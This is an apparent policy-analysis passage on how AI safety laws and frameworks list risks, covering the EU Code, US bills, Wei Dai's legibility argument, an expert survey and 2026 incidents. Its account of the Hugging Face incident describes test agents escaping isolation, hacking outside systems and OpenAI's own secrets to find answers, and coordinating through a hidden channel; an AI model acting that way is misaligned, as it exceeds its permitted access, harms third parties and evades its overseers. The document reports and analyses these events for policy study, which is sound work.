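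### The European Code

The European Union published its *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies can voluntarily use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, and its safety chapter applies to models that carry systemic risk. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, and Meta refused.

The Code requires every signatory to assess four specified risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. All but manipulation match the American texts. Signatories must also follow a structured process to identify other systemic risks, considering possible dangers to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, as well as what is known about the model and similar ones.

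The Code also asks signatories to consider general abilities as sources of risk, including long-term planning, evading human oversight and automating AI research. Karnofsky had not worked out tripwires for planning or evading oversight because nobody could say which harm they would lead to. The Code's drafters could include both abilities because the Code only asks companies to consider them and sets no automatic penalty for having them.

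The Code covers the fraudulent agent more easily because it has no floor of 50 casualties or $1 billion and no single-incident condition. Deceiving 400,000 people might count as harmful manipulation, which covers deception aimed at large populations. If it didn't, a company that followed the process honestly should still identify large-scale fraud among the other risks. Serious harm to property is also a reportable incident under the AI Act.

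The effect of the duty to look for further risks depends on how well companies carry it out. A signatory that doesn't want to find any can go through the process and record that it found none, which would be hard to disprove. The four specified risks already have an established literature and tests, so staff will naturally spend their time on them. Still, Europe was asking, at least on paper, for something that most of the companies Stelling and colleagues studied hadn't volunteered. The European Commission's AI Office can question a thin assessment, and it has more discretion to do so than an American agency would under any of the bills.

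The American drafters were trying to limit that discretion. A European company can't know in advance which additional risks the AI Office will expect it to have found, but it does know that a disagreement usually leads to a request for more work before any fines.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the Illinois requirements to publish frameworks and hire auditors begin a year later. All three apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's revoked executive order.

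The FRONTIER Act has not become law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). As introduced, it would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the relevant state laws. A state that brought back an open list, like the one in SB 1047, could not have attached those duties to it. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let more protective state laws survive, but she had not released the full text by the end of that month.

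Trahan may have to proceed without her co-author, Obernolte. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that he had not yet signed on to the changes. Unpassed bills expire when Congress's two-year term ends in early January, so Trahan will have to reintroduce hers in a House and Senate that Democrats will control. It will compete with a catastrophic-risk bill drafted by three senators, including the majority leader, John Thune, and with another, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), that would give the Homeland Security Department shutdown powers.

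Anthropic's draft remains a private proposal with no sponsor in Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described it in November as an early draft and one of several competing proposals. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws, which it admitted was "not precise enough", but it hasn't announced any change to the list of risks.

According to the Politico report that Lau and colleagues relay, Trahan's revision would broaden the federal approach by widening incident reporting and requiring developers to disclose recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI largely by itself) and submit it to audit. Companies have had thresholds for recursive self-improvement since 2023, and Karnofsky and Painter both treated it as the best available warning of dangers that nobody can list. No American statute or bill in the table mentions it.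 As reported, the new duties would concern disclosure and audits, so a company whose models had begun to improve themselves would have to tell the government, but the Secretary could not stop the company for that reason alone.

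## Late 2025: the argument that listed risks crowd out the general one

Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* appeared on LessWrong on 4 November 2025, five weeks after Newsom signed California's closed list into law. Dai, a computer engineer best known for his work on cryptography and digital currency, has long written about AI safety. He argued that solving the dangers company leaders can already see may leave the world less safe. He was writing about how researchers should choose their problems and didn't mention legislation, but his argument suggests how work on listed dangers could make the unlisted ones worse. That is a more serious charge than saying people are too busy to deal with both.

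### How solving one problem could worsen another

Dai called a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and illegible if it is obscure, hard to follow or in a common blind spot. He expected leaders not to release an AI system, or allow its release, while a legible problem remained unsolved. Solving a legible problem therefore brings the release forward. This leaves researchers less time to solve the illegible problems, which don't delay release because leaders don't recognise them. Dai concluded that, for someone trying to prevent an existential catastrophe, work on highly legible problems has "low or even negative expected value", and compared it to work that makes AI more capable.

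He thought the most valuable work was making illegible problems legible, so that they too would hold up a release. He ranked this above trying to solve them, because a company is unlikely to adopt the solution to a problem its leaders don't believe in.

The argument depends on whether a company's leaders would delay a release because of a visible problem, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company could release a powerful system in two years. Specialists could solve a visible problem in that time if they gave it priority, but would otherwise need four years. A hidden problem will take three years either way. Each problem has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it is unsolved at release. If the specialists prioritize the visible problem, the company releases the system in year two with only the hidden problem unsolved, and the risk is 10%. If they don't, the leaders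 could wait until year four, when both problems are solved, or release the system in year two anyway, with a risk of 1 − 0.9², or 19%.

With these numbers, giving priority to the visible problem increases the risk only if the leaders would have had more than about a 47% chance of waiting. If the visible problem were twice as dangerous, that figure would rise to about 64%. The example also assumes that somebody uses the extra time to solve the hidden problem, but Dai expected researchers and funders to neglect problems that leaders don't understand. If nobody is working on the hidden problem, waiting only postpones the catastrophe.

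The post gave no examples of either kind of problem. When a reader asked for one, Dai replied that for most AI companies, the legible problems that actually hold up a release include helping terrorists build bioweapons. He therefore classed biological misuse as legible, but applying his argument to company thresholds and statutes is an inference. One reader, who had spent part of the previous month thinking about CBRN threats from AI, said the post had slightly reduced how much they cared about protecting against them.

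In Dai's argument, a threshold and the safeguards that satisfy it have opposite effects. If a model crosses a biological threshold and the company lacks adequate safeguards, the company has to hold the model back, which protects people from every danger the model poses, listed or not. Once the safeguards work, the company can release it. After Amazon dealt with its model's radiological result, for example, those tests no longer prevented a release, whatever other dangers the model had. Dai's reasoning therefore counts against devoting scarce researchers to satisfying the rule and against treating a pass as proof of general safety, but not against putting biology in a rule.

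Dai made a related criticism of MIRI in the discussion below his post. He thought it concentrated too much on takeover by a misaligned AI, one whose aims differ from those its makers intended, because after a breakthrough in alignment the public would see no remaining reason to hold back superintelligence, even though other serious problems would still be unsolved. People who worry about general capability can therefore make the same mistake as people who worry only about pathogens if they rest their case on a single danger.

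### Whether leaders wait

Several readers doubted that leaders would hold back a system because of a problem they could see. One called that expectation "the halt assumption" and pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after its chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to push companies into releasing a system even if someone had clearly shown that it had a 20% chance of catastrophe. If these readers are right, leaving the visible problem unsolved gains no time and, in the invented example, only raises the risk from 10% to 19%.

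Dai answered that anyone who doubted the assumption could replace "legible" problems with problems that are "actually likely to gate deployment", and the argument would still hold. It would, but it would apply to fewer problems, and somebody would have to find out which ones. The record for biology is mixed. Anthropic and OpenAI took precautions with Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent, so the problem did affect their releases. But the filters were in place when the products came out, and it is unclear whether either company waited long for them. If a company can deal with a problem in time for the launch, solving it sooner would hardly speed up the release.

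Dai wrote the post after wondering why he felt bad about Joseph Carlsmith joining Anthropic to work on alignment. One reader raised a further objection, that a poor model specification, the document that sets out how Anthropic's models should behave, was extremely unlikely to make the company slow down. Without Carlsmith, the reader argued, the specification would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon. This is a good reply because it describes work on a visible problem that makes a system safer without bringing its release forward. The same could be true of much of the work on biological safeguards if companies would have released their models anyway.

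The same reader thought that the best time to work on a danger may be just after it becomes legible, because researchers can then run experiments on it. Dai had compared legible and illegible problems assuming they were equally easy to make progress on, but a problem that people can demonstrate is usually easier to study.

Dai divided problems into two groups for simplicity, but he acknowledged that legibility comes in degrees. Another reader pointed out that trying to solve a partly legible problem may be a good way to make it more legible. For example, researchers ran the laboratory trials of AI help for beginners to find out how much a model helps, and the results also gave officials a better idea of what the danger is. Dai's footnote mentions a similar point that he attributes to Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center. Aligning today's models may be a necessary preparation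 for aligning much more capable ones, so solving the more legible problem may be part of solving the less legible one.

Delaying a model's release protects less against a misaligned system than against terrorists, who generally need access to the model. Two readers agreed that a catastrophe could begin during training or testing, before a company releases anything. For example, a misaligned system could cause one while its developer uses it only internally.

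Five days later Dai published *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a list of the problems he had spent years trying to explain, many of them philosophical. One reader proposed ranking them by how plausible a story anyone could tell about the catastrophe each would cause. This reader argued that the longer a problem has gone without a clear story, the more likely it is to be harmless. That is reasonable for an obscure problem in philosophy, but applied strictly, it would require an illustrative example for every concern, and officials would hear only about dangers that make a good story. The general capability concern would meet this requirement, since people have told many stories about it.

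Dai ended the follow-up with a proposal that doesn't require anyone to explain each hidden problem. Decision-makers could accept that there are probably important safety problems that neither they nor their advisers understand, and that deciding based only on the visible ones is very risky. He also wrote in the discussion that pausing or stopping AI development should be "plan A". A legislature could act on that advice by stopping all AI development, but it would have difficulty turning the advice into a threshold, for the same reason that "could be dangerous" is hard to enforce.

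### Who would take the other routes

How much a rule against one route achieves depends on who would otherwise have used that route. The following figures are also invented.

If a highly capable agent has five independent routes to a catastrophe, each with a 0.3 probability of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.83. Even if a regulator closes one route completely, the chance falls only to 1 − 0.7⁴, or 0.76.

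Now suppose that five attackers each know only one route, all different, and each succeeds with the same probability of 0.3. On average, 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 succeed. Closing one route stops one attacker, and the average falls to 1.2, a reduction of 20%. If instead there is only one route, closing it reduces the risk from 0.3 to zero.

The five attackers better represent misuse, because they are different people with different skills, and each may be able to exploit only one kind of help. A misaligned system is more like the agent with five routes, since it could choose any route still open. A regulator who closes the biological route therefore substantially reduces the threat from terrorists but does much less about a misaligned system.

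However, the chance that at least one of the five attackers succeeds also falls only from 0.83 to 0.76. If a single success would end civilisation, closing a route would help equally in both cases. The cases differ because most attacks by people would be terrible but wouldn't end civilisation, so each one prevented is a separate gain. Human attackers can also switch routes. After failing with biological weapons, Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995 with sarin, a nerve agent. Conversely, a misaligned system of modest ability might have only one workable route. For a beginner who wants to kill millions, a contagious organism may be the only practical method, because other weapons don't spread by themselves. A list that covers nearly all the danger from today's models could cover much less of the danger as models acquire more routes.

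A regulator can also make every route a little harder. If each of the agent's five routes worked with probability 0.25 instead of 0.3, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 0.76. Blocking one route completely and leaving the other four at 0.3 gives about the same result, so a modest safeguard on every route can reduce the risk as much as a perfect safeguard on one. Whether the biological rules help against a misaligned system therefore depends largely on how much of the required protection is specific to biology.

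### What biological safeguards do for other dangers

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which reports a survey of AI experts, that much risk mitigation is general. One model can enable cyberattacks, spread disinformation and speed up weapons development, so measures applied to the model itself can reduce many risks at once. Their examples are alignment techniques, security for model weights, input filtering and output classification.

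These measures don't transfer equally well to other risks. Security against theft works whatever the thief wants, as Karnofsky had pointed out, and it probably also makes it harder for a system to copy itself out. In the invented example, weight security lowers the probability of several routes, while refusing to discuss viruses lowers only one. The software that scans conversations has to be adapted to look for other crimes, since a classifier trained to recognise dangerous biology won't detect an agent inventing debts. The habit of testing before release may be the most useful by-product. It gives a company testers, a schedule and managers who are used to hearing that a model isn't ready, although the biological tests themselves reveal little about deception.

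Another defence of the list is political. In The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps* (May 2025), Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas law school urged Congress to concentrate on AI abilities that let people do what was previously impossible or limited to a few well-funded groups. He listed bioweapons among the most urgent examples. He thought such rules could pass because both parties care about national security and because narrow rules leave most businesses alone. He would leave what he called "boring AI", such as scheduling software and educational tutors, to existing law.

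The legislative record gives this some support, since California's bill with a closed list of risks became law and its bill with an open list didn't. But the one that passed, SB 53, was also much milder, so the type of list may have had little to do with the result. A concrete danger may be necessary to get a law through, but it clearly isn't enough, since Congress hasn't passed any of the specific bills before it.

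Defenders can also reply that biological misuse deserves a rule for its own sake. Dai calculated the value of safety work "from an x-risk perspective", which counts only existential catastrophes. An engineered pandemic that killed five million people would count for little unless it also threatened humanity's future. Someone who cares about those deaths can accept everything Dai says about deployment and still think the biological safeguards are worth building.

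### Ordinary and gradual harms

Other critics object to the lists for the opposite reason. They think rules about mass casualties distract from harms that are already happening or that build up slowly. One reader of Dai's follow-up argued that companies sell products that put people out of work and fill the internet with poor content because those products are profitable, so making leaders understand a problem achieves nothing if acting on it would cost them money. The reader wanted AI safety advocates to ally with people harmed by AI now, support lawsuits over matters such as copyright and suicides, and help spread control of AI more widely. Dai agreed with some of this but thought spreading control would make almost every problem on his list worse.

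Gradual harms can be large. Saeri and colleagues describe an argument that power is now widely shared partly because economies and governments need people's work and consent. If AI replaced enough of what people contribute, strikes, consumer boycotts and votes might lose their force. No weapons threshold would detect this, and the single-incident condition in the American laws excludes it however large the damage becomes. Safeguards built into a model wouldn't stop it either. Saeri and colleagues assign such problems to competition policy, labour protections and other institutions, so the argument from shared safeguards does not apply to these problems.

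Frazier made the opposite complaint, that legislators around the world spend most of their effort on ordinary harms such as deepfakes, bias and loss of privacy and leave the new threats largely unaddressed. Researchers at MIT have collected some evidence on which dangers legislators neglect. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rate how thoroughly 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026 dealt with each of 24 AI risks. The documents most often addressed system security, robustness and failures of governance, and rarely addressed environmental harm, the devaluation of human effort or interactions between several AI systems. The MIT AI Risk Initiative rated about 1,000 mostly American documents by the same method. It found power centralisation among the five least covered risks and privacy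 and transparency among the five most covered, with weapons in neither group.

This suggests that Frazier was partly right about where attention goes, and that the critics who worry about gradual harms were right too. Weapons lists dominate the laws for frontier models but not American AI policy as a whole, so they are unlikely to be the main reason officials write so little about concentration of power.

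The counts are rough, though. They include bills that never passed and leave out general laws on employment and competition, which already address some gradual harms. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the language model tended to mark a risk as covered when a document merely used the language of governance, and its *AI Governance Map* warns that the ratings for "governance failure" are too unreliable to use. Counting documents also doesn't show what they require. For nearly every risk, fewer than half of the documents mentioning it described detailed measures, according to Hung and colleagues. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, an Effective Altruism Forum post comparing 21 laws, company policies and other instruments, found that companies' voluntary policies gave the strongest coverage of frontier risks.

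### How 272 experts ranked the risks

Between September and November 2025, Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study that offers a way to check whether the lists match what specialists worry about. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons in between. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds.

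For each of the 24 risks they knew about, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that the risk might cause by late 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments took no further measures against AI risks, then assuming that they took practical, cost-effective ones. The table gives the average chance of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest average severity and for AI misalignment, beside the contents of California's SB 53.

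| Risk | No further measures | Practical measures | On SB 53's list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | In part: weapons, unsupervised attacks and crimes, and evading control, but not persuasion |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | CBRN weapons, but cyberattacks only without human oversight |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | No |
| Competitive dynamics (a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems) | 16.6% | 7% | No |
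| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% | No |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% | If the model evades control or commits certain crimes |

The top two categories correspond closely to the distinction between misuse and general capability. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who use AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, weapons development and self-copying that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. The experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe from each category differ by half a percentage point, far less than the uncertainty in either figure. Expert opinion therefore supports legislators in putting weapons near the top of their lists, but not in treating weapons as a substitute for the general concern.

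All participants were also asked to name the three risks that concerned them most, including risks outside their own field. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality each had 21.6%. Almost three-quarters of the experts left weapons and cyberattacks out of their top three, and three of the five most common choices are missing from the American lists. The European Code covers more of these risks because it includes harmful manipulation.

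Policy matches the experts better on who should act. The experts gave the main responsibility for most risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and the frontier laws place their duties on developers. In TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk*, one participant called it a major finding that the groups most vulnerable to AI risks were also the least responsible for them.

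The percentages deserve less trust than the ranking. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried. Participants estimated severity only in their own fields, where they may be most concerned, and between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. Estimates also depend heavily on the threshold for catastrophe. Forecasting tournaments that set it at about 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030.

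The study's "Weapons and cyberattacks" category includes malware and autonomous weapons as well as pathogens, so the results don't show how much of the 21% was due to biological weapons. An expert worried mainly about cyberattacks would also have rated this category highly.

The high rating for competitive dynamics also matters for Dai's argument. If experts are right that a race could push developers into releasing unsafe systems, leaders are less likely to wait until the problems they can see are solved. Solving those problems would then do less to hasten a release and more to reduce the harm it causes. Practical measures lowered the estimated risk from this race by about ten percentage points, as much as for dangerous capabilities and slightly more than for weapons. None of the American lists includes the race, though. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work, and they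 caution that a risk with a high starting estimate has more room to fall.

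## 2026: cyber capability and escaped agents test the lists

Events in 2026 tested the lists better than a survey of experts' fears could, because they showed how real dangers arose and who noticed them. If the lists were causing neglect, some of the year's serious events should have involved a danger that nobody had listed, or a listed danger that got past the tests meant to catch it.

The four best-known events all involved cyberattacks, which Biden's order and the first policies of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already listed. So a missing category can't explain what went wrong.

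### Mythos and a 90-minute deadline

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview came first, in April. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes a model that could find and exploit weaknesses in the software behind power grids, financial networks and hospitals. Anthropic gave selected companies and government agencies early access so they could repair their systems before more people could use the model. SecureBio calls this an "ad hoc success" because it depended on one company's decision.

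Security experts had warned for years that models were passing the milestones that would make them useful to attackers. Nobody could predict exactly when a model would become dangerous, and no outside rule specified what should happen when one did.

This became obvious two months later, when Anthropic released Fable to the public. Officials feared that users could get around the model's safeguards and informally raised the issue. According to SecureBio, the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using Fable, and Anthropic withdrew it worldwide. The department has since lifted its restrictions but can reimpose them. Cyberattacks had been on official lists for almost three years, but officials still had to improvise because listing a danger does not establish who will respond to it or how.

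### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test how well a model can exploit software flaws. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests to measure the most its models could do. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that models under test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers. The models included the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

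The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets there.

No person directed the attack, and OpenAI found no sign that the agents had a hostile aim. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that kept working on tasks they couldn't solve. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, about 22%, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they used the board to share discoveries and divide up the work, and some abandoned their own tasks to collect access and passwords for the group. Most already had the correct answers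 but wrongly believed that the scoring program also checked how they had found them, so the attack gained them nothing.

This is some of the best real-world evidence so far for one part of the general capability concern. Nintil's essay on the 2022 arguments had to assume that somebody gives an AI system a hostile goal. These agents were only trying to pass an exam, and they still took control of other people's computers. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators called the attack a major warning shot and said it might be the last one we get.

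This evidence, though, is a poor guide to how often agents would hack systems without permission in ordinary use. The agents were taking an unsupervised hacking test, so they were already hacking with permission before they did it without permission. In later tests, OpenAI found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software of the ordinary ChatGPT product. Some agents also refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

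### Warnings from outside the thresholds

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 "High" for cybersecurity, one level below "Critical". A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems by itself, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. Nolan (2026) quotes three policy advocates who thought the attack met this description or that OpenAI had to explain why it didn't. One of them, Tyler Johnson of the watchdog group the Midas Project, also thought this could be disputed, because the policy refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and the ones the agents used might not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the rating.

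If the advocates were right, the attack was the first proof that a model had crossed the threshold, so the threshold provided no advance warning. The attack began in the capability evaluation that should have supplied that proof safely.

OpenAI had other warnings, but they came from staff and security tools, not from the thresholds. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May. An internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. After an outage in early July, the security team rebuilt the affected service without understanding what the agents had been using it for. The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, and OpenAI linked them to the attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

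OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these evaluations. It estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI used what it learned from the attack to improve the software for its investigation. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI had concentrated this monitoring on training and internal use, which it considered the riskiest activities. It neglected testing, a gap that no list of harms would have identified.

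A dispute that began in February makes a better case for neglect. OpenAI's policy calls for protections against a model deceiving or working against its developers when the model is rated High for cybersecurity and the company uses it heavily. Safety experts told Fortune that OpenAI had failed to add these protections for an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that they applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it said this model had not shown. A protection against loss of control therefore depended on long-range autonomy, an ability that OpenAI studied but had not made a tripwire. Johnson pointed out that the agents in July had clearly shown this ability. It is harder to say whether the missing protections would have prevented the attack, since they were meant for internal use and OpenAI was running a test.

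Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates Anthropic's misconfigured tests back to April. Cyberattack was again the listed category, and the companies' tests again caused harm before they gave a useful warning. At the very least, the public learned of Anthropic's breaches months after they began.

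### Would the attack have counted under the FRONTIER Act?

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI's announcement, so the attack is a good test of the bill's definitions. The table assumes that both models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train.

| Part of the definition | Facts of the attack | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| *Catastrophic risk:* help with a CBRN or cyber weapon | No person received help with a weapon | No |
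| *Catastrophic risk:* cyberattack or theft without meaningful human oversight | Agents broke into Hugging Face and copied private data without a person directing them | Yes |
| *Catastrophic risk:* evading the developer's control | Agents left the environment that was supposed to isolate them | Yes |
| *Catastrophic risk:* more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | No reported injuries, and no reported loss near that size | Not by the attack itself |
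| *Catastrophic risk:* a single incident | Several days and more than one victim, but one connected effort | Probably |
| *Reportable incident:* loss of control | Agents acted outside their limits for days before OpenAI understood what was happening | Probably |
| *Reportable incident:* deceiving the developer to defeat its controls | Agents used hidden channels, but may not have been trying to mislead OpenAI | Unclear |

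The attack fits two of the three items on the closed list, but it falls short of the minimum for casualties and damage. However, the harm only has to be foreseeable, so a regulator could argue that a system able to do this to an AI company could do it to a payment network or a group of hospitals, and that such an attack has been foreseeable since July. The attack would have been good evidence of a catastrophic risk, even though it was not a catastrophe itself.

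That evidence might not have led to an emergency order, because OpenAI had already deactivated and encrypted the research model. According to a summary of the bill by Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce would normally have to give a company notice and a chance to fix the problem, and would have to withdraw an order once the risk had passed. An order covering OpenAI's other models would have been more useful, but the Secretary would have needed separate evidence about them.

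The duty to report is clearer. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary whose writer says they have no legal training, reads the bill as covering any model that breaks out of its testing environment. OpenAI's lawyers could point out that the bill doesn't define loss of control, and that OpenAI wrote only that its models' abilities "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". That would be a weak defence, because the agents spent days taking unauthorised actions inside two companies without their developer knowing.

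The date of the report would have mattered more. The bill's 72-hour limit runs from when a company learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If the alert of 27 June was enough, the report would have been due on 30 June, 11 days before the breach at Hugging Face. If the limit ran from 19 July, when the security team understood the problem, the report would have been due on 22 July, a day after OpenAI's public disclosure. The law would have given officials advance warning if a company "learns" something when its on-call staff see it, but not if it learns only when its leaders understand what it means. Members of the public could also submit reports under the bill, so Hugging Face could have reported without waiting for OpenAI.

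Under California's SB 53, which was already in force, OpenAI probably would not have had to report the attack unless regulators treated the agents' hidden messages as deception. This is close to the clearest evidence of neglect, but the attack was excluded because of the law's injury condition for reports, not because of its list, which includes both autonomous cyberattacks and loss of control.

### Astra and a threshold that worked

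OpenAI's thresholds did better a few weeks later. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, the company could no longer rule out Critical abilities in an unreleased model, Astra. After more tests, *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the model had reached that level, the first to do so. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later with stronger protections, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes.

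In this case, a test for a listed danger provided a warning before release, and the company added safeguards in response. These safeguards had drawbacks similar to those of the biological filters. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that they might mistakenly block legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

It is hard to tell how much of the caution came from the threshold. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development* attributes the slowdown to both Astra's results and the Hugging Face attack. Yet the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Astra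 had no part in the attack, though Axios reports that another internal model from the same family gave itself administrator access to OpenAI's systems during a separate test on 19 July. After these incidents, OpenAI would probably have read any worrying score more carefully.

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the first warning. As one would expect from Dai's argument, the cyber threshold stopped preventing the release once OpenAI thought its protections were adequate.

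Some of OpenAI's new precautions apply regardless of the threshold. It now monitors the reasoning of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in training or tests, whichever listed dangers it poses. Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) confirmed that it was rewriting the document. The monitoring rule is a general capability trigger, and a fairly practical one, because applying it means comparing a new model with an existing one instead of predicting what catastrophe the new model might cause. But OpenAI adopted the rule after the agents had shown why it was needed.

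### Cyber moves ahead of biology

In 2023 Amodei asked senators to focus on the dangers of the next few years, particularly in biology. By mid-2026, according to SecureBio, Mythos had put cyber risk at the top of the American AI agenda. Trump's June executive order selects models for voluntary testing based only on their cyber abilities. He signed it days before Obernolte and Trahan published the forerunner of the FRONTIER Act, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

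Cyber replaced biology as the vivid example in the executive orders. Biden's order gave biological weapons a lower reporting threshold and several special studies, while Trump's has no equivalent for biology. In Congress, drafters added to the list without removing anything. The FRONTIER Act lists cyber weapons beside the four older kinds, and Obernolte and Trahan's June draft already covered the risk that a model might get around its developer's oversight. Companies also kept their biological filters. Public attention moved to cyber much more completely than the legal texts did.

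Cyber also came first because a model that finds a software flaw can attack through the same computer, while someone with a laboratory still has to make any virus a model describes. Trials with beginners suggest that this is a serious obstacle. Even if the lists had been perfectly balanced, the first real incidents would have been in cybersecurity.

SecureBio fears that AI's biological capabilities will catch up with its cyber capabilities while officials are focused on other risks. Its essay predicts a "Bio Mythos" moment, when a model acquires a dangerous biological ability and governments have to improvise as they did with Fable. SecureBio cites its Bio Capabilities Index, which combines several tests into one score. It acknowledges that some newer models score lower than their predecessors because they refuse more questions, but argues that scores are rising overall across model generations.

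A reader of the essay rightly asked how anyone could prove that a higher index makes a non-expert more dangerous in a laboratory and not merely better at tests. Hong's trial found no clear benefit for beginners, even though the models did well on question sets. SecureBio partly concedes the point, since it argues that biological danger will appear as a gradual increase in uplift with no single clear line. SecureBio also has an interest in the answer because it makes the kind of tests it wants governments to adopt, although that doesn't make its argument wrong.

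How legible a risk seems depends on which other risks officials compare it with, and this changes the usual account of why biology was listed early. Biology looked legible in 2023 because the alternative was loss of control. SecureBio treats biology as harder to observe and measure than cyberattacks, where a model either gets into a system or doesn't.

SecureBio proposes regular access for independent testers, standard tests for comparing models fairly, and a national rule requiring people to prove who they are before using advanced biological abilities. Only the identity rule is inherently about biology. A government with testers inside the companies could have them examine cyber skills, deception or anything else. It would then depend less on guessing which example will be next, whereas creating a separate programme after each scare would always leave officials preparing for the previous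 one.

### Rules about what a system does

The main alternative to a list of weapons is a list of behaviours. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would require large AI companies to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after a "covered incident", which U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) defines by four triggers:

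- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- A system hides an ability, intention or action from the software that monitors it or can shut it down.
- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend.

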